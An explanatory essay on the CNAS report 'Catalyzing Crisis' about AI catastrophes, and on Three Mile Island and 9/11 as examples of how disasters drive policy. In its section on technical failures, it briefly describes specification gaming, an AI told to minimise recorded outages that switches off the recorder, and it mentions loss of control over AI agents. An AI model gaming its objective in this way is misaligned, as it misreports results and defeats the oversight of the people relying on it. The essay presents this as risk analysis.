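# Past disasters as catalysts for policy: the CNAS report "Catalyzing Crisis" on AI catastrophes

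## What does the report argue, and what does it count as a catastrophe?

*Catalyzing Crisis: A Primer on Artificial Intelligence, Catastrophes, and National Security* is a 42-page report on how artificial intelligence could cause or worsen a catastrophe. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote it, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy, published it on 11 June 2024. Drexel and Withers write for national security officials, mostly American, who already plan for nuclear escalation, biological attack or financial collapse but may not yet have considered how AI might affect these threats.

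Drexel worked mainly on the technological rivalry between America and China, and had earlier done research in Xinjiang and worked for the UN's migration agency. Withers had been a policy analyst in the New Zealand government. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of research on AI risk, supported the report. A sceptic could question the report's independence on that basis, although Drexel later argued in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) that the American focus on catastrophic AI risk was counterproductive, because it gave China room to win other countries over with a more hopeful vision of the technology.

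### The gap between two debates

"Catalyzing Crisis" begins by complaining that two topics have taken up most of the public debate about AI since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. One is the harm AI already does, such as bias and discrimination, and the other is whether future systems might wipe out humanity. Drexel and Withers point to a range of events between these two that would be enormous but leave most of the world intact. Their examples are a biological weapon built with AI's help, a financial meltdown set off by trading systems, and an accidental exchange of fire between AI-enabled command systems. They add that AI can also make a crisis of any origin harder to handle by degrading the information the public relies on.

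*Catalyzing Crisis* gives officials several reasons to care about catastrophes short of extinction. These are less speculative than extinction, the AI capabilities they would require are closer, and many of the dangers are variants of ones the US government already treats as priorities. In mid-2024 the report also argued that there was still time to act. Deep-learning systems did not yet significantly change the catastrophic risk in any single field, at least not obviously, since their use in high-risk fields had barely begun. That assessment is now dated, because the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, from May 2026, describes AI systems already entering biological research, cyber operations and military decision-making.

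The middle ground was less empty in 2024 than the complaint suggests. Drexel and Withers themselves mention OpenAI's Preparedness team, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (safety rules that tighten as models grow more capable) and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries affirmed that AI could do catastrophic harm. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had also published a survey, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in 2023. It cites a 2018 CNAS paper by Richard Danzig on militaries losing control of the technologies they race to acquire. The complaint therefore fits public argument better than the work of specialists.

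The report's intended readers may need less persuading now. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, so a little caution about the framing seems fair.

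### A scale of crises

Drexel and Withers blame much of the confusion on people using "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. To address this, they sort crises on a scale by how well a state can respond. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of the state, has effects that are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged", and causes large-scale loss of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

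Suppose attackers use an AI system to find flaws in the software that controls a power grid and to write code that exploits them. If they knock out one substation and a town loses power for an evening, that is an emergency. The utility sends a crew and the hospital runs its generator. If several utilities use the same software, the outage may cover a whole region for a week, which would be a disaster. American states plan for outages like this. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Innovative Approaches to Consequence Management* deals with a prolonged outage across much of the state and draws lessons from Hurricane Helene, COVID-19 and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

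The attack becomes a catastrophe when the failure spreads across the country and to everything that depends on electricity. Water pumps stop, then card payments, then fuel deliveries, and hospital generators run out of fuel. The national government has to take charge but cannot do so for the first days or weeks. Specialists call the underlying danger systemic cyber risk, the possibility that one failure somewhere in cyberspace spreads until the damage is catastrophic (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, *Systemic Cyber Risk*, 2022).

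Even a blackout in many countries at once would probably leave some governments able to restore power, so it is hard to see how this attack alone could cause extinction or permanent collapse. An existential event seems to require a different mechanism, not just a larger attack, which is another reason to keep the two terms separate.

On this scale, the same cyberattack could be a disaster in a well-prepared country and a catastrophe in a fragile one. If a country has spare transformers, trained crews and neighbours that can sell it power, regional authorities might restore electricity within a week. If it has an ageing grid, little money and a government that much of the country ignores, the outage could spread, people could die from lack of clean water, and the national government could lose control.

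That follows from the definition and is not obviously a flaw. Disaster researchers think about harm in much the same way. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) traces global catastrophes to hazards that escalate when they meet matching vulnerabilities and exposures. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel writes of AI that advanced countries and those less equipped to cope with a serious failure bear the hazards of progress unequally. A relative definition also means that officials can prevent some catastrophes by preparing for them. A government that stockpiles transformers and rehearses for blackouts can turn what would have been a catastrophe into a disaster, even if the attackers are no weaker.

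But this definition makes a poor threshold for a rule that developers everywhere must follow, because nobody can say in advance whether a given AI failure would be a catastrophe without naming the country it would hit. The word "mismanaged" is a bigger problem, because it makes the government's performance part of the definition. Emergency managers use Hurricane Katrina as an example of a catastrophe, and a better response in 2005 might have kept it lower on the scale. If bad management helps make an event a catastrophe, then the claim that badly governed states will have more AI catastrophes is partly true by definition. Drexel and Withers make a claim of this kind about China.

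Drexel and Withers's proposal has not ended the muddle they complained of, and other writers define catastrophe differently. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which discusses Chinese emergency planning, counts an AI incident as a catastrophe if it does at least as much harm as a major natural disaster, and dozens of deaths can be enough. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reserve "global catastrophic risk" for incidents that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. A week-long blackout that killed sixty people would be a catastrophe by the first definition but nowhere near one by RAND's. For Drexel and Withers, it would depend on which state it hit.

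### Four dimensions of AI safety

Drexel and Withers group 22 issues in AI safety into four "dimensions." They do not try to predict which catastrophes are most likely, because that depends heavily on where people install the technology.

*Catalyzing Crisis* first discusses three kinds of new capabilities: dangerous, emergent and latent. An emergent capability appears unintentionally as developers make a model larger or train it further. A latent capability is already in the model, but nobody has found it yet. In both cases, a company can release a system without knowing everything it can do. Drexel and Hannah Kelley (2023) gave an example in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a *Foreign Affairs* article published a year before the report. People had combined existing models and got a system that was better at planning and carrying out chemical experiments.

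The second dimension covers technical failures. In specification gaming, a system follows its instructions literally but in a way its designers did not want, as when software told to minimise recorded outages learns to switch off the recorder. A system can also lack robustness, the ability to keep working in conditions unlike its training data, such as the coldest week in fifty years. If it is poorly calibrated, its confidence does not match how often it is right, and an operator cannot tell when to doubt it. All of these failures can happen without an attacker. *AI Accidents*, an earlier primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that growing dependence on fragile AI systems would put lives at risk through accidents alone.

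Eight of the 22 issues, the largest group, concern what happens when an organisation builds AI into a complex system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine and let it make judgments that people should make. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* discusses this bias on the battlefield. The lumberjack effect means that the more of a job automation does, the worse people cope when it fails. Its name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. Tight coupling means that one part of a system affects the next too fast for anyone to step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow made that term central to the study of accidents, starting with Three Mile Island.

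The last category is the conditions under which people develop AI. Competition between companies, and between countries, rewards whoever releases first. Where safety culture is weak, warnings go unheeded. The report also includes "engineering memory life cycles", meaning that a profession forgets its failures as the engineers who lived through them retire.

Experts do not weigh these dimensions equally. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presents an expert list of catastrophic risks with dangerous capabilities first and competitive dynamics fourth, which match the first and last dimensions well. The other three risks are weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information, so none of the five matches automation bias or tight coupling. Either those experts underrate the risk of gradually integrating AI into grids and hospitals, or Drexel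 and Withers overrate it. Drexel and Withers' emphasis on that risk suits their readers, who run such systems.

*Catalyzing Crisis* predicts that the issues will do the most harm in combination, and a hypothetical grid failure shows why that is plausible. A vendor rushing to beat a rival sells a utility a load-balancing model that it has not tested in extreme cold. The operators come to trust the model and forget how to run the grid by hand. In a hard winter, the model fails while reporting full confidence, and because the grid is tightly coupled, the fault spreads across three states before anyone overrides the model. If any one of these factors had been absent, the outage might have stayed small. *Converging Risks* likewise stresses how AI changes the way global risks interact.

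This argument rests on plausibility, however, and nobody has measured how often such combinations occur. An official can't tell from a list of 22 interacting problems which to fix first. But if a catastrophe requires several failures at once, fixing even one of them may be enough to stop it.

### Two uses of history

Drexel and Withers write that past incidents in finance, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and nuclear command and control hint at the catastrophes AI might cause. Drexel and Kelley had already named three such incidents. In the "flash crash" of 2010, algorithmic trading temporarily wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. In 2022, drug researchers reported that an AI system had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in under six hours. NotPetya, a cyberattack that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, infected computers across the world.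 It even spread back to Russia, which is why Drexel later used it to illustrate loss of control over AI agents.

These incidents are only suggestive evidence about AI. The flash crash and NotPetya involved nothing like today's models. The 40,000 molecules did come from an AI system, but they existed only as a list on a computer and hurt nobody. None of the three was a catastrophe on Drexel and Withers's scale. They are closer to warning shots, incidents that make a danger visible while doing much less harm than a catastrophe would. They make it credible that fast, automated systems can escape their makers' control, but they don't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

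Past disasters can also matter as causes of political change, and in that role their resemblance to AI matters less than how people responded to them. In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. A policy window is the limited period in which a stalled proposal can pass because attention and political will have shifted. A focusing event can open a policy window, but somebody still needs to have a proposal ready.

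The idea that disasters make reform easier is old. *Catastrophe is not the end but the beginning*, a history of American disaster law, cites Samuel Prince's study of Halifax, Nova Scotia, where a munitions ship exploded in December 1917 and killed almost 2,000 people. Prince thought such disasters prepared the ground for progress. The same history cites Claire Rubin, who calls large disasters focusing events because they expose deficiencies in laws and plans. According to MITRE's *Holistic Criticality Management of National Systems* (2024), experts had identified terrorism, semiconductor supply and pandemics as emerging threats by the mid-1980s, well before each became a crisis and drew a major national response.

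Drexel and Kelley rely on this second use when they write that American disasters tend to raise public awareness and bring stronger safety measures. Their example is Ohio, where legislators were working on new rules after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in February 2023. The summary and introduction of *Catalyzing Crisis* emphasize backlash instead, in which opinion and regulation turn against a whole technology after an accident. Drexel and Withers worry that the response to an accident will go too far, and they hope that a better grasp of the risks will help America avoid "incidents that could hamstring development due to public backlash".

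Other writers illustrate that worry with Three Mile Island and 9/11, though the report's summary and introduction do not. A March 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law and policy, cites the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island as a warning of how quickly public support for a promising technology can collapse. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, cite the attacks of September 11, 2001, which reversed the Bush administration's plan to reduce American commitments abroad.

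## What did Three Mile Island change, and does it support a warning about AI?

The accident at Three Mile Island made American nuclear plants safer to operate, and afterward American utilities stopped starting new ones. People often conflate these two changes. The Just Security article that uses the accident as a warning for AI is about the halt in building, so its warning is only as strong as the evidence that the accident caused the halt.

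### The accident and the reforms

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had supplied the grid for just a year when it failed. A closed loop of water, kept liquid by high pressure, carried heat from the core to a second loop, where steam drove the turbines. On 28 March 1979 the main pump on the second loop stopped. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, describes what followed. Pressure rose in the first loop, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, and a relief valve opened, all as designed. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel did not show this, so cooling water drained away while the fuel kept giving off heat.

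Emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators didn't realise the reactor was losing water and cut the flow to a trickle, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). About half of the core melted, but the steel vessel around it held.

The accident released little radiation. Csereklyei puts the average dose within 16 kilometres at about 80 microsieverts, while Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, use an estimate of 17 microsieverts for the Harrisburg area. Europeans receive around 2,000 microsieverts a year from natural sources. Csereklyei knew of no study that had found an effect on cancer or infant mortality. The clean-up cost about a billion dollars, but the accident fell far short of a catastrophe on Drexel and Withers's scale.

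The plant's operators could have had a warning. The same valve fault had occurred eighteen months earlier at another plant, Davis-Besse, and engineers had asked for a notice to go to all similar plants, but the request got lost in the administrative process.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. It wanted to abolish the existing form of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and to postpone new operating licences. Carter kept the agency and reorganised it.

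*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history of the reforms, describes how little was required of plant operators before the accident. A person could qualify with a high-school education and two years in power plants, only one of them in a nuclear plant. The pass mark was 70 percent, and the training covered daily routine and minor faults but not major accidents. After 1979 the NRC raised its training standards, tightened its inspections, and made a workable emergency plan for the surrounding area a condition of an operating licence. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, notes that the agency also expanded a programme under which two inspectors live near each plant, and opened an operations centre staffed around the clock.

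The utilities also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had good reason to take it seriously, since an accident at any one plant would hurt them all.

Poberejsky and Gex report that American reactors produced about 60 percent of their maximum output until 1985 and 90 percent by 2000, which is an indirect sign that the plants became safer. Output measures reliability more than safety, but a plant that keeps breaking down is unlikely to be safe. Some of the credit belongs to a reform that came before the accident. Until Congress split it up in 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which one critic compared to letting a fox guard a henhouse. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) presents evidence that dismantling the industry's cosy political arrangements, which began well before the accident, improved safety.

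The existing industry also survived, although the flow of new projects stopped. Nuclear plants supplied about 7 percent of American electricity in 1974, nearly 11 percent in 1982 and 18 percent in recent years.

### The backlash argument and its numbers

Walker and Wellock write that supporters of nuclear power already thought in the 1950s that an accident could destroy the industry or set it back many years. They also worried about overregulating it, and one AEC commissioner, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might end the industry before it began. In practice the AEC put promotion first, and by the summer of 1971 public distrust of the agency was growing and support for nuclear power was falling. Officials can evidently accept that an accident would cause a damaging backlash and still fail to act on it.

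CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* raises the same worry about AI. The Just Security article, listed on CNAS's site as *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), concludes that if a backlash would dry up investment and let rivals catch up, people who want fast progress have an interest in preventing accidents, and modest oversight now is less harmful to them than a crackdown later. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) likewise presents managing AI risks as a way to drive American leadership.

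Just Security's article links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide and reports that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

Both figures appear to come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, whose *Splitting Atoms* (2011) covers 123 countries between 1965 and 2000. Fuhrmann used a logit model, a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no event. In outline it looks like this:

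log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·A + c·X

Here p is the chance that a country builds a reactor in a given year. A is 1 in the period after an accident and 0 otherwise, and X stands for the other variables in the model, such as national income and dependence on imported energy. If b is negative, countries became less likely to build reactors after the accident.

If a country had a 10 percent chance of building in a given year, a 72 percent fall would cut that to 2.8 percent. The figure measures the change in a country's chance of building, not the amount of construction lost worldwide, so "a 72 percent decline in construction" is at best a loose description. The bigger problem is that A also includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time and is missing from X, and a lot changed in the energy business around 1979.

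Csereklyei got a different result with a different test, using data from 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The test measures how much reactor capacity each country started building each year, accounting for how much it had started the year before and its energy use. In the main version of the model, the worldwide coefficient for Three Mile Island is −0.02, with a p-value of 0.92, so results like these would be unremarkable if the accident had no effect. Chernobyl's coefficient is −0.82 and highly significant. In the version published in *Ecological Economics* in 2014, Csereklyei again found no worldwide effect for Three Mile Island but a clear one for Chernobyl.

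This method is prone to flukes, because Csereklyei tried 30,504 combinations for every country and kept the one that fitted best to decide how long each accident's influence lasted. In the results, a small Swiss accident in 1969 appears to have affected reactor building in China decades later, which Csereklyei considers unlikely.

The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Fuhrmann found that accidents deter construction most in democracies and in countries that have not yet invested in nuclear power. Csereklyei studied mostly countries that had already invested. Three Mile Island could have discouraged newcomers while hardly affecting established builders outside America. Even so, the 72 percent figure is not a settled fact.

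The evidence on the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan also depends on what one counts. Common Dreams (2012), quoting *The Guardian*, reports that work began on 38 reactors between 2008 and 2010 but on only two in 2011–12. That comparison, made in March 2012, sets three full years against little more than one. *In the Shadow of Tomioka*, a paper from the London School of Economics, reports that the number of reactors proposed, planned or under construction rose from 547 to 558 in the year after the disaster. Construction starts are probably the better guide, because plans are easy to make. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and committed to closing the rest.

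### Why did American companies stop building?

The best-known case against blaming the accident for the decline of US nuclear power comes from Hultman and Koomey (2013), who note that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Csereklyei cites a count of nearly 100 orders cancelled after the accident. Together, these figures imply around 65 earlier cancellations, though the two counts may use different definitions. On his own site, Koomey gives the short answer "no" under the title *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*

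Utilities were pulling out because of weak demand and high costs. Demand for the round-the-clock power that reactors supply had grown by 6 or 7 percent a year in the 1960s, but that growth ended with the oil crisis of 1973. Utilities had ordered plants to meet demand that never came. Costs sometimes reached ten times the original budget, partly because nearly every plant had its own design and needed its own review. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five plants on three sites with three reactor designs, and its bond default was one of the largest municipal defaults in American history.

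High interest rates made delay expensive, because a reactor earns nothing until it runs. A utility that has borrowed a billion dollars at 10 percent pays $100 million in interest for each year the opening is delayed. But when Csereklyei tested this explanation on American data, neither real interest rates nor inflation had a significant effect. However, real rates began to climb in 1979, the year of the accident, and it is very difficult to separate their effect from the accident's using data from a single country.

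Poberejsky and Gex argue that the accident had a large effect. They accept that cancellations began before 1979 but look at which projects companies gave up. Before the accident, companies had abandoned only three reactors on which construction had begun. Between 1980 and 1984 they abandoned 32. A company loses far more money by abandoning a partly built reactor than by cancelling an order, so the kind of cancellation seems to have changed.

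They then estimate how many reactors America would have built without the accident. They use a method called synthetic control, which combines data from other countries into an artificial America whose record matches the real one up to 1979. They attribute any later gap between the two to the accident. The gap is about 200 reactors. They also estimate that nuclear power could have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent some 2.3 million early deaths from air pollution. If that is even roughly right, the reaction to Three Mile Island caused vastly more deaths than the accident did.

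I̶t is hard to accept the full estimate, however.

The method assumes that America would have kept pace with the other countries, but America had cheap coal and private utilities, while countries such as France and China had governments determined to build reactors. Poberejsky and Gex also conclude that, without the accident, reactors would be about three times as powerful and the American grid nearly five times as large. But they write that demand was growing too slowly for the plants utilities had announced in the 1970s, so it is unclear who would have bought all that electricity.

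According to a summary by Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, Cooper (2012) takes a position between these two in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*. Construction costs were already rising rapidly before the accident, and the safety rules that followed made them rise faster. This view fits the evidence best. The industry was already in decline by 1979, and the accident made it more expensive to finish a reactor and much harder to justify starting one. No one knows how many half-built plants would have been finished without the accident.

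The industry's troubles continued after the fear faded. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration is now lending a billion dollars to restart it, 46 years after the accident.

### Would an AI accident have the same effect?

Csereklyei observes that the severity of a nuclear accident is often not the main reason for its political impact. American history supports this. In 1961 an experimental army reactor in Idaho killed three operators. In 1975 a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Neither accident changed the country's politics the way Three Mile Island did, even though Three Mile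 Island hurt nobody.

The circumstances in 1979 were different. Americans had been arguing about reactor safety for a decade. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. The television networks gave about 40 percent of their evening news to the accident in the first week of the crisis. The company that ran the plant had to take back reassuring statements it had made. Government experts disagreed in public about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and thousands of people left their homes.

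Public opinion shifted quickly after the accident. *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power* cites CBS polls in which support for new plants fell from 69 percent of Americans in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. That left the country roughly evenly split, and stronger opposition came later. Just Security's article treats the two-thirds majority against expansion in 1984 as part of the accident's legacy. But the researcher Rosa, who studied 26 years of polls, told IEEE Spectrum that much of the change in the early 1980s coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.

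Several of these conditions hold for AI. The public has heard years of argument about its dangers, films have made the worst cases familiar, and Just Security's article notes that most Americans are more concerned than excited about it. A strong reaction to an AI accident is therefore plausible. But Three Mile Island is only one accident, which makes it weak evidence, and American politics is more partisan than it was in 1979, so voters might divide along party lines.

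The role of circumstances also weakens the advice CNAS draws from the case. Its article calls for preventing a large-scale AI disaster, but Three Mile Island was a small accident. If a minor failure at the wrong moment can set off a backlash, a government that prevents every catastrophe may still face a backlash. Developers would also need to handle small failures honestly, because the false reassurances of 1979 did much to destroy trust.

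Even more importantly, AI models are harder to restrict than reactors. In 1981 the United States had 71 working reactors, each with a known address and a federal licence. The NRC could stop a project by withholding a permit, or ruin it by delaying it. A developer can copy a trained AI model in minutes and run it for millions of customers. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no regulator can recall every copy. It would therefore be hard for a backlash to remove AI that people already use, and many of them would fight to keep it, whereas hardly anyone in 1979 felt that way about the source of their electricity.

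Training the most advanced models is closer to the nuclear case. A few companies do it in enormous data centres that need land, power, local permission and years of investment before they pay off. Opponents could delay these data centres much as they delayed reactors. Such a backlash would slow the next generation of AI but leave the current one in use, including whatever had caused the accident. It could also mainly affect the developers best able to make new models safe, while sparing the more careless users of existing ones.

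The nuclear record gives some support to CNAS's fear of losing ground to China, but the worldwide 72 percent figure is the wrong evidence for it, because no rival would have gained if an American accident had stopped construction everywhere. Csereklyei's results imply that the effect on construction was mostly limited to America, while France went on to get about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s. Fuhrmann's finding that democracies react more strongly also supports the fear. Chernobyl is an exception, since it happened in a dictatorship and Russia took about twenty years to start another plant, but the Soviet Union's collapse probably explains much of that delay.

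## What did 9/11 change, and when do disasters fail to bring reform?

People still argue about how much Three Mile Island caused, but the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, clearly led to the security laws that followed. It is less clear where those laws came from and whether they addressed the right problem.

### Laws from the shelf

On 26 October 2001, President Bush signed the USA Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. On 19 November he signed the law that set up the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over passenger screening from the airlines' contractors. The Homeland Security Act, signed on 25 November 2002, merged 22 agencies and 170,000 employees into a Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the largest federal reorganisation since the 1940s according to *Summary of Department of Homeland Security Legislation*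 (Gold, 2002). In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the CIA and the other intelligence agencies.

The plan for a homeland security agency predated the attacks. The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, recommended one in its *Road Map for National Security* (2001), dated 31 January. The commission thought a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years and that the government had no coherent structure to meet it. It wanted to build the agency out of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), as Air Force Magazine's *Hart–Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense* (2001) reported in April. Little happened until September. Ten days after the attacks, senators held a hearing on whether the government was organised for such threats. The hearing record, the Senate Committee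 on Governmental Affairs' *Responding to Homeland Threats* (2001), reprints the commission's report.

Even then the proposal took fourteen months to become law. Bush at first preferred a small White House office and, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library, put Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, in charge of it eleven days after the attacks. Members of Congress introduced several bills before the one that passed, and the administration didn't send its own plan until June 2002. Having a draft ready shortened the debate over what to build, but people still had to push for it.

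The idea behind the intelligence post is even older. A study for Congress suggested in 1955 that someone other than the head of American intelligence should run the CIA day to day, so that the head could coordinate all intelligence work. Congress created the post almost half a century later.

The 9/11 attacks mostly gave policy specialists a chance to enact ideas they already had, according to Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University who has long studied what governments do after disasters. In *The World Changed Today* (2004), he tested the popular view that the attacks changed everything and found that terrorism was already a familiar subject among these specialists.

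Aviation security shows how a stock of policy ideas builds up. A bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland in 1988, and TWA flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996. Each time, officials debated new security measures and adopted only some of them. Drawing on Birkland's work, Warnement (2015) reports in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* that many of the rest were "on the shelf" by 2001. The TWA explosion therefore helped prepare the response to 9/11, even though investigators eventually traced it to a fuel tank rather than terrorism.

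Birkland did find some innovation in cockpit security. This makes sense, because crews had learned to assume that hijackers wanted to land and to cooperate with them. Nobody had a full set of proposals for dealing with hijackers who wanted to fly the plane themselves.

Some attacks on aircraft bring large policy changes and others hardly any. The 2007 thesis *Policy change in aviation security, Canada and the United States, 1985-2005* links the difference to the size of the attack, but also to its target, who the attackers were and how ingenious they were. All of these affect how much risk the public perceives.

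If crises tend to turn existing proposals into policy, the quality of those proposals matters, and some of them are bad. Birkland's example is the invasion of Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies used 9/11 to push for it, although Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks. An AI accident would likewise help anyone with a bill ready, whether or not the bill would have prevented the accident.

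### Was the response well aimed?

The best-known economic criticism comes from the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They ask how many attacks the extra spending would have to face each year to pay for itself. In outline, the spending breaks even when

N × L × r = C

where N is the number of attacks a year that would succeed without the new measures, L is the loss from each, r is the share of the risk that the new measures remove, and C is their yearly cost. Mueller and Stewart put C at $75 billion. Take L as $100 million, for a car bomb like the one that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010, and r as a generous 45 percent. N then comes to about 1,667, which is more than four attacks every day.

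Defenders of the spending reply that America has not suffered another attack on the scale of 9/11. That is weak evidence by itself, since it had not suffered one before 2001 either. They also point out that nobody can count the plots that security measures deterred, and that the worst attacks would be far bigger than a car bomb. The last point is a strong one, because the bigger the attack, the less often it would have to be expected to justify the spending: about once every 14 months for an attack that did $200 billion of damage, but only once every thirty years for a nuclear explosion that cost $5 trillion. So the disagreement is mostly about the chance of very rare and very large attacks, for which there is almost no data. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophes will have the same problem.

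Judgments about particular measures depend less on such guesses. In an earlier study, from 2008, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved and that armed air marshals cost about $180 million. Both measures addressed hijacking, so overestimating the danger would make both look more cost-effective than they were. The doors also belonged to the one area where Birkland found new thinking.

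In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that 9/11 revealed few problems with emergency management. The Arlington County fire department ran the response at the Pentagon reasonably well. New York lost its emergency operations centre and had to move it twice, but kept working. The failures that let the attacks happen were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Yet the FBI and the CIA stayed out of the new Department of Homeland Security, while FEMA, which had less political support, became part of it.

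Hart and Rudman had proposed making FEMA the core of the new agency. Instead, it became a small part of a department preoccupied with terrorism and lost its responsibility for preparedness. Federal grants for local equipment to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks were spread so widely that small cities had plenty while New York and Washington had too little. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

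Birkland and a co-author later blamed the failed response to Hurricane Katrina more on the focus on homeland security than on the division of powers between Washington and the states, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's page *Thomas A. Birkland*. But Birkland accepts that FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks and that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the better-run agency of the 1990s. Congress returned responsibility for preparedness to FEMA in 2006.

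### Attention without learning

A government can react strongly to a disaster without learning anything from it. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, Birkland separates cases by whether anyone investigated seriously and whether the changes followed from the findings.

The Patriot Act fails on both counts, since in Birkland's view Congress passed it without any real analysis. The act creating DHS became law two days before the act creating the 9/11 Commission, so the commission's findings cannot have shaped it. Some aviation safety investigations had the opposite problem. They were careful, but cost or politics stopped anyone from acting on them. Birkland also uses the term "fantasy learning documents" for reports that exist mainly to hide officials' mistakes, such as the Bush White House's account of Katrina.

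The successful reform among his cases followed the breakup of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Investigators established that foam from a fuel tank had damaged a wing. NASA then required much closer inspection of the heat shields and took steps against falling foam. The training reforms after Three Mile Island were similar, because they addressed faults that investigators had found. In both cases, experts could trace a physical failure, and an agency or industry had the power to fix it. Both conditions might be missing after an AI accident, since engineers often cannot explain why a model did what it did.

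Passing a law does not prove that officials have learned, either. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* follows American policy on limiting flood and earthquake damage in advance. One study found that each dollar spent this way brings four dollars in benefits, and Congress wrote the approach into several laws. But between 1988 and mid-1996, the main programme for this work spent less than 2 percent of what the government spent on general disaster relief, and most communities could get the money only after a disaster. Birkland attributes this to voters, who reward politicians for generous relief and hardly notice damage that never occurs.

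One programme, Project Impact, did try to prepare communities for disasters. Its supporters credited it for the light damage an earthquake did in Seattle in early 2001. The Bush administration ended the programme that year, which was easy because FEMA's director had started it without a law from Congress and it was too new to have much evidence that it worked.

Governments that learn from disasters can still learn too narrowly. *Beyond Fukushima*, a CNAS paper by Danzig, Saidel and Hosford (2012), compared the nuclear disaster in Japan with Hurricane Katrina. Both countries had plenty of experience with disasters. After the Kobe earthquake of 1995, Japan strengthened buildings, installed early warning systems and improved coordination in the cabinet office. Some of this worked in 2011. Prime Minister Naoto Kan sent 20,000 troops at once and eventually 106,000, whereas the prime minister in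 1995 had been slow to send troops.

But the two disasters had six problems in common. Officials did not understand what was happening, even after 100 hours. Aid depended more on what was available than on what people needed. National and local authorities quarrelled over who was in charge, evacuations went badly, the public stopped trusting the government, and nobody had planned properly for long-term recovery. Japan had data meant for projecting where the radiation would go but did not give residents near the plant accurate forecasts, and some of them relied on what they knew about the seasonal winds.

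After the accident, for example, American suppliers would not send Japan potassium iodide pills, which help protect the thyroid from radiation, without protection from lawsuits. Japanese officials concluded that this protection would require a new law. Japan later built up its own stock of the pills and decided that it no longer needed the law, which left the problem unsolved for every other medicine.

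Danzig and colleagues recommend planning for all hazards together. A team that handles many kinds of emergency gets regular practice, while one built for a single rare danger tends to lose money and staff when the danger doesn't appear. If they are right, an office dedicated solely to AI catastrophes may be underfunded and understaffed by the time one happens. Responders would still need some specialist knowledge, since a flood team cannot tell whether an AI model is safe to switch back on.

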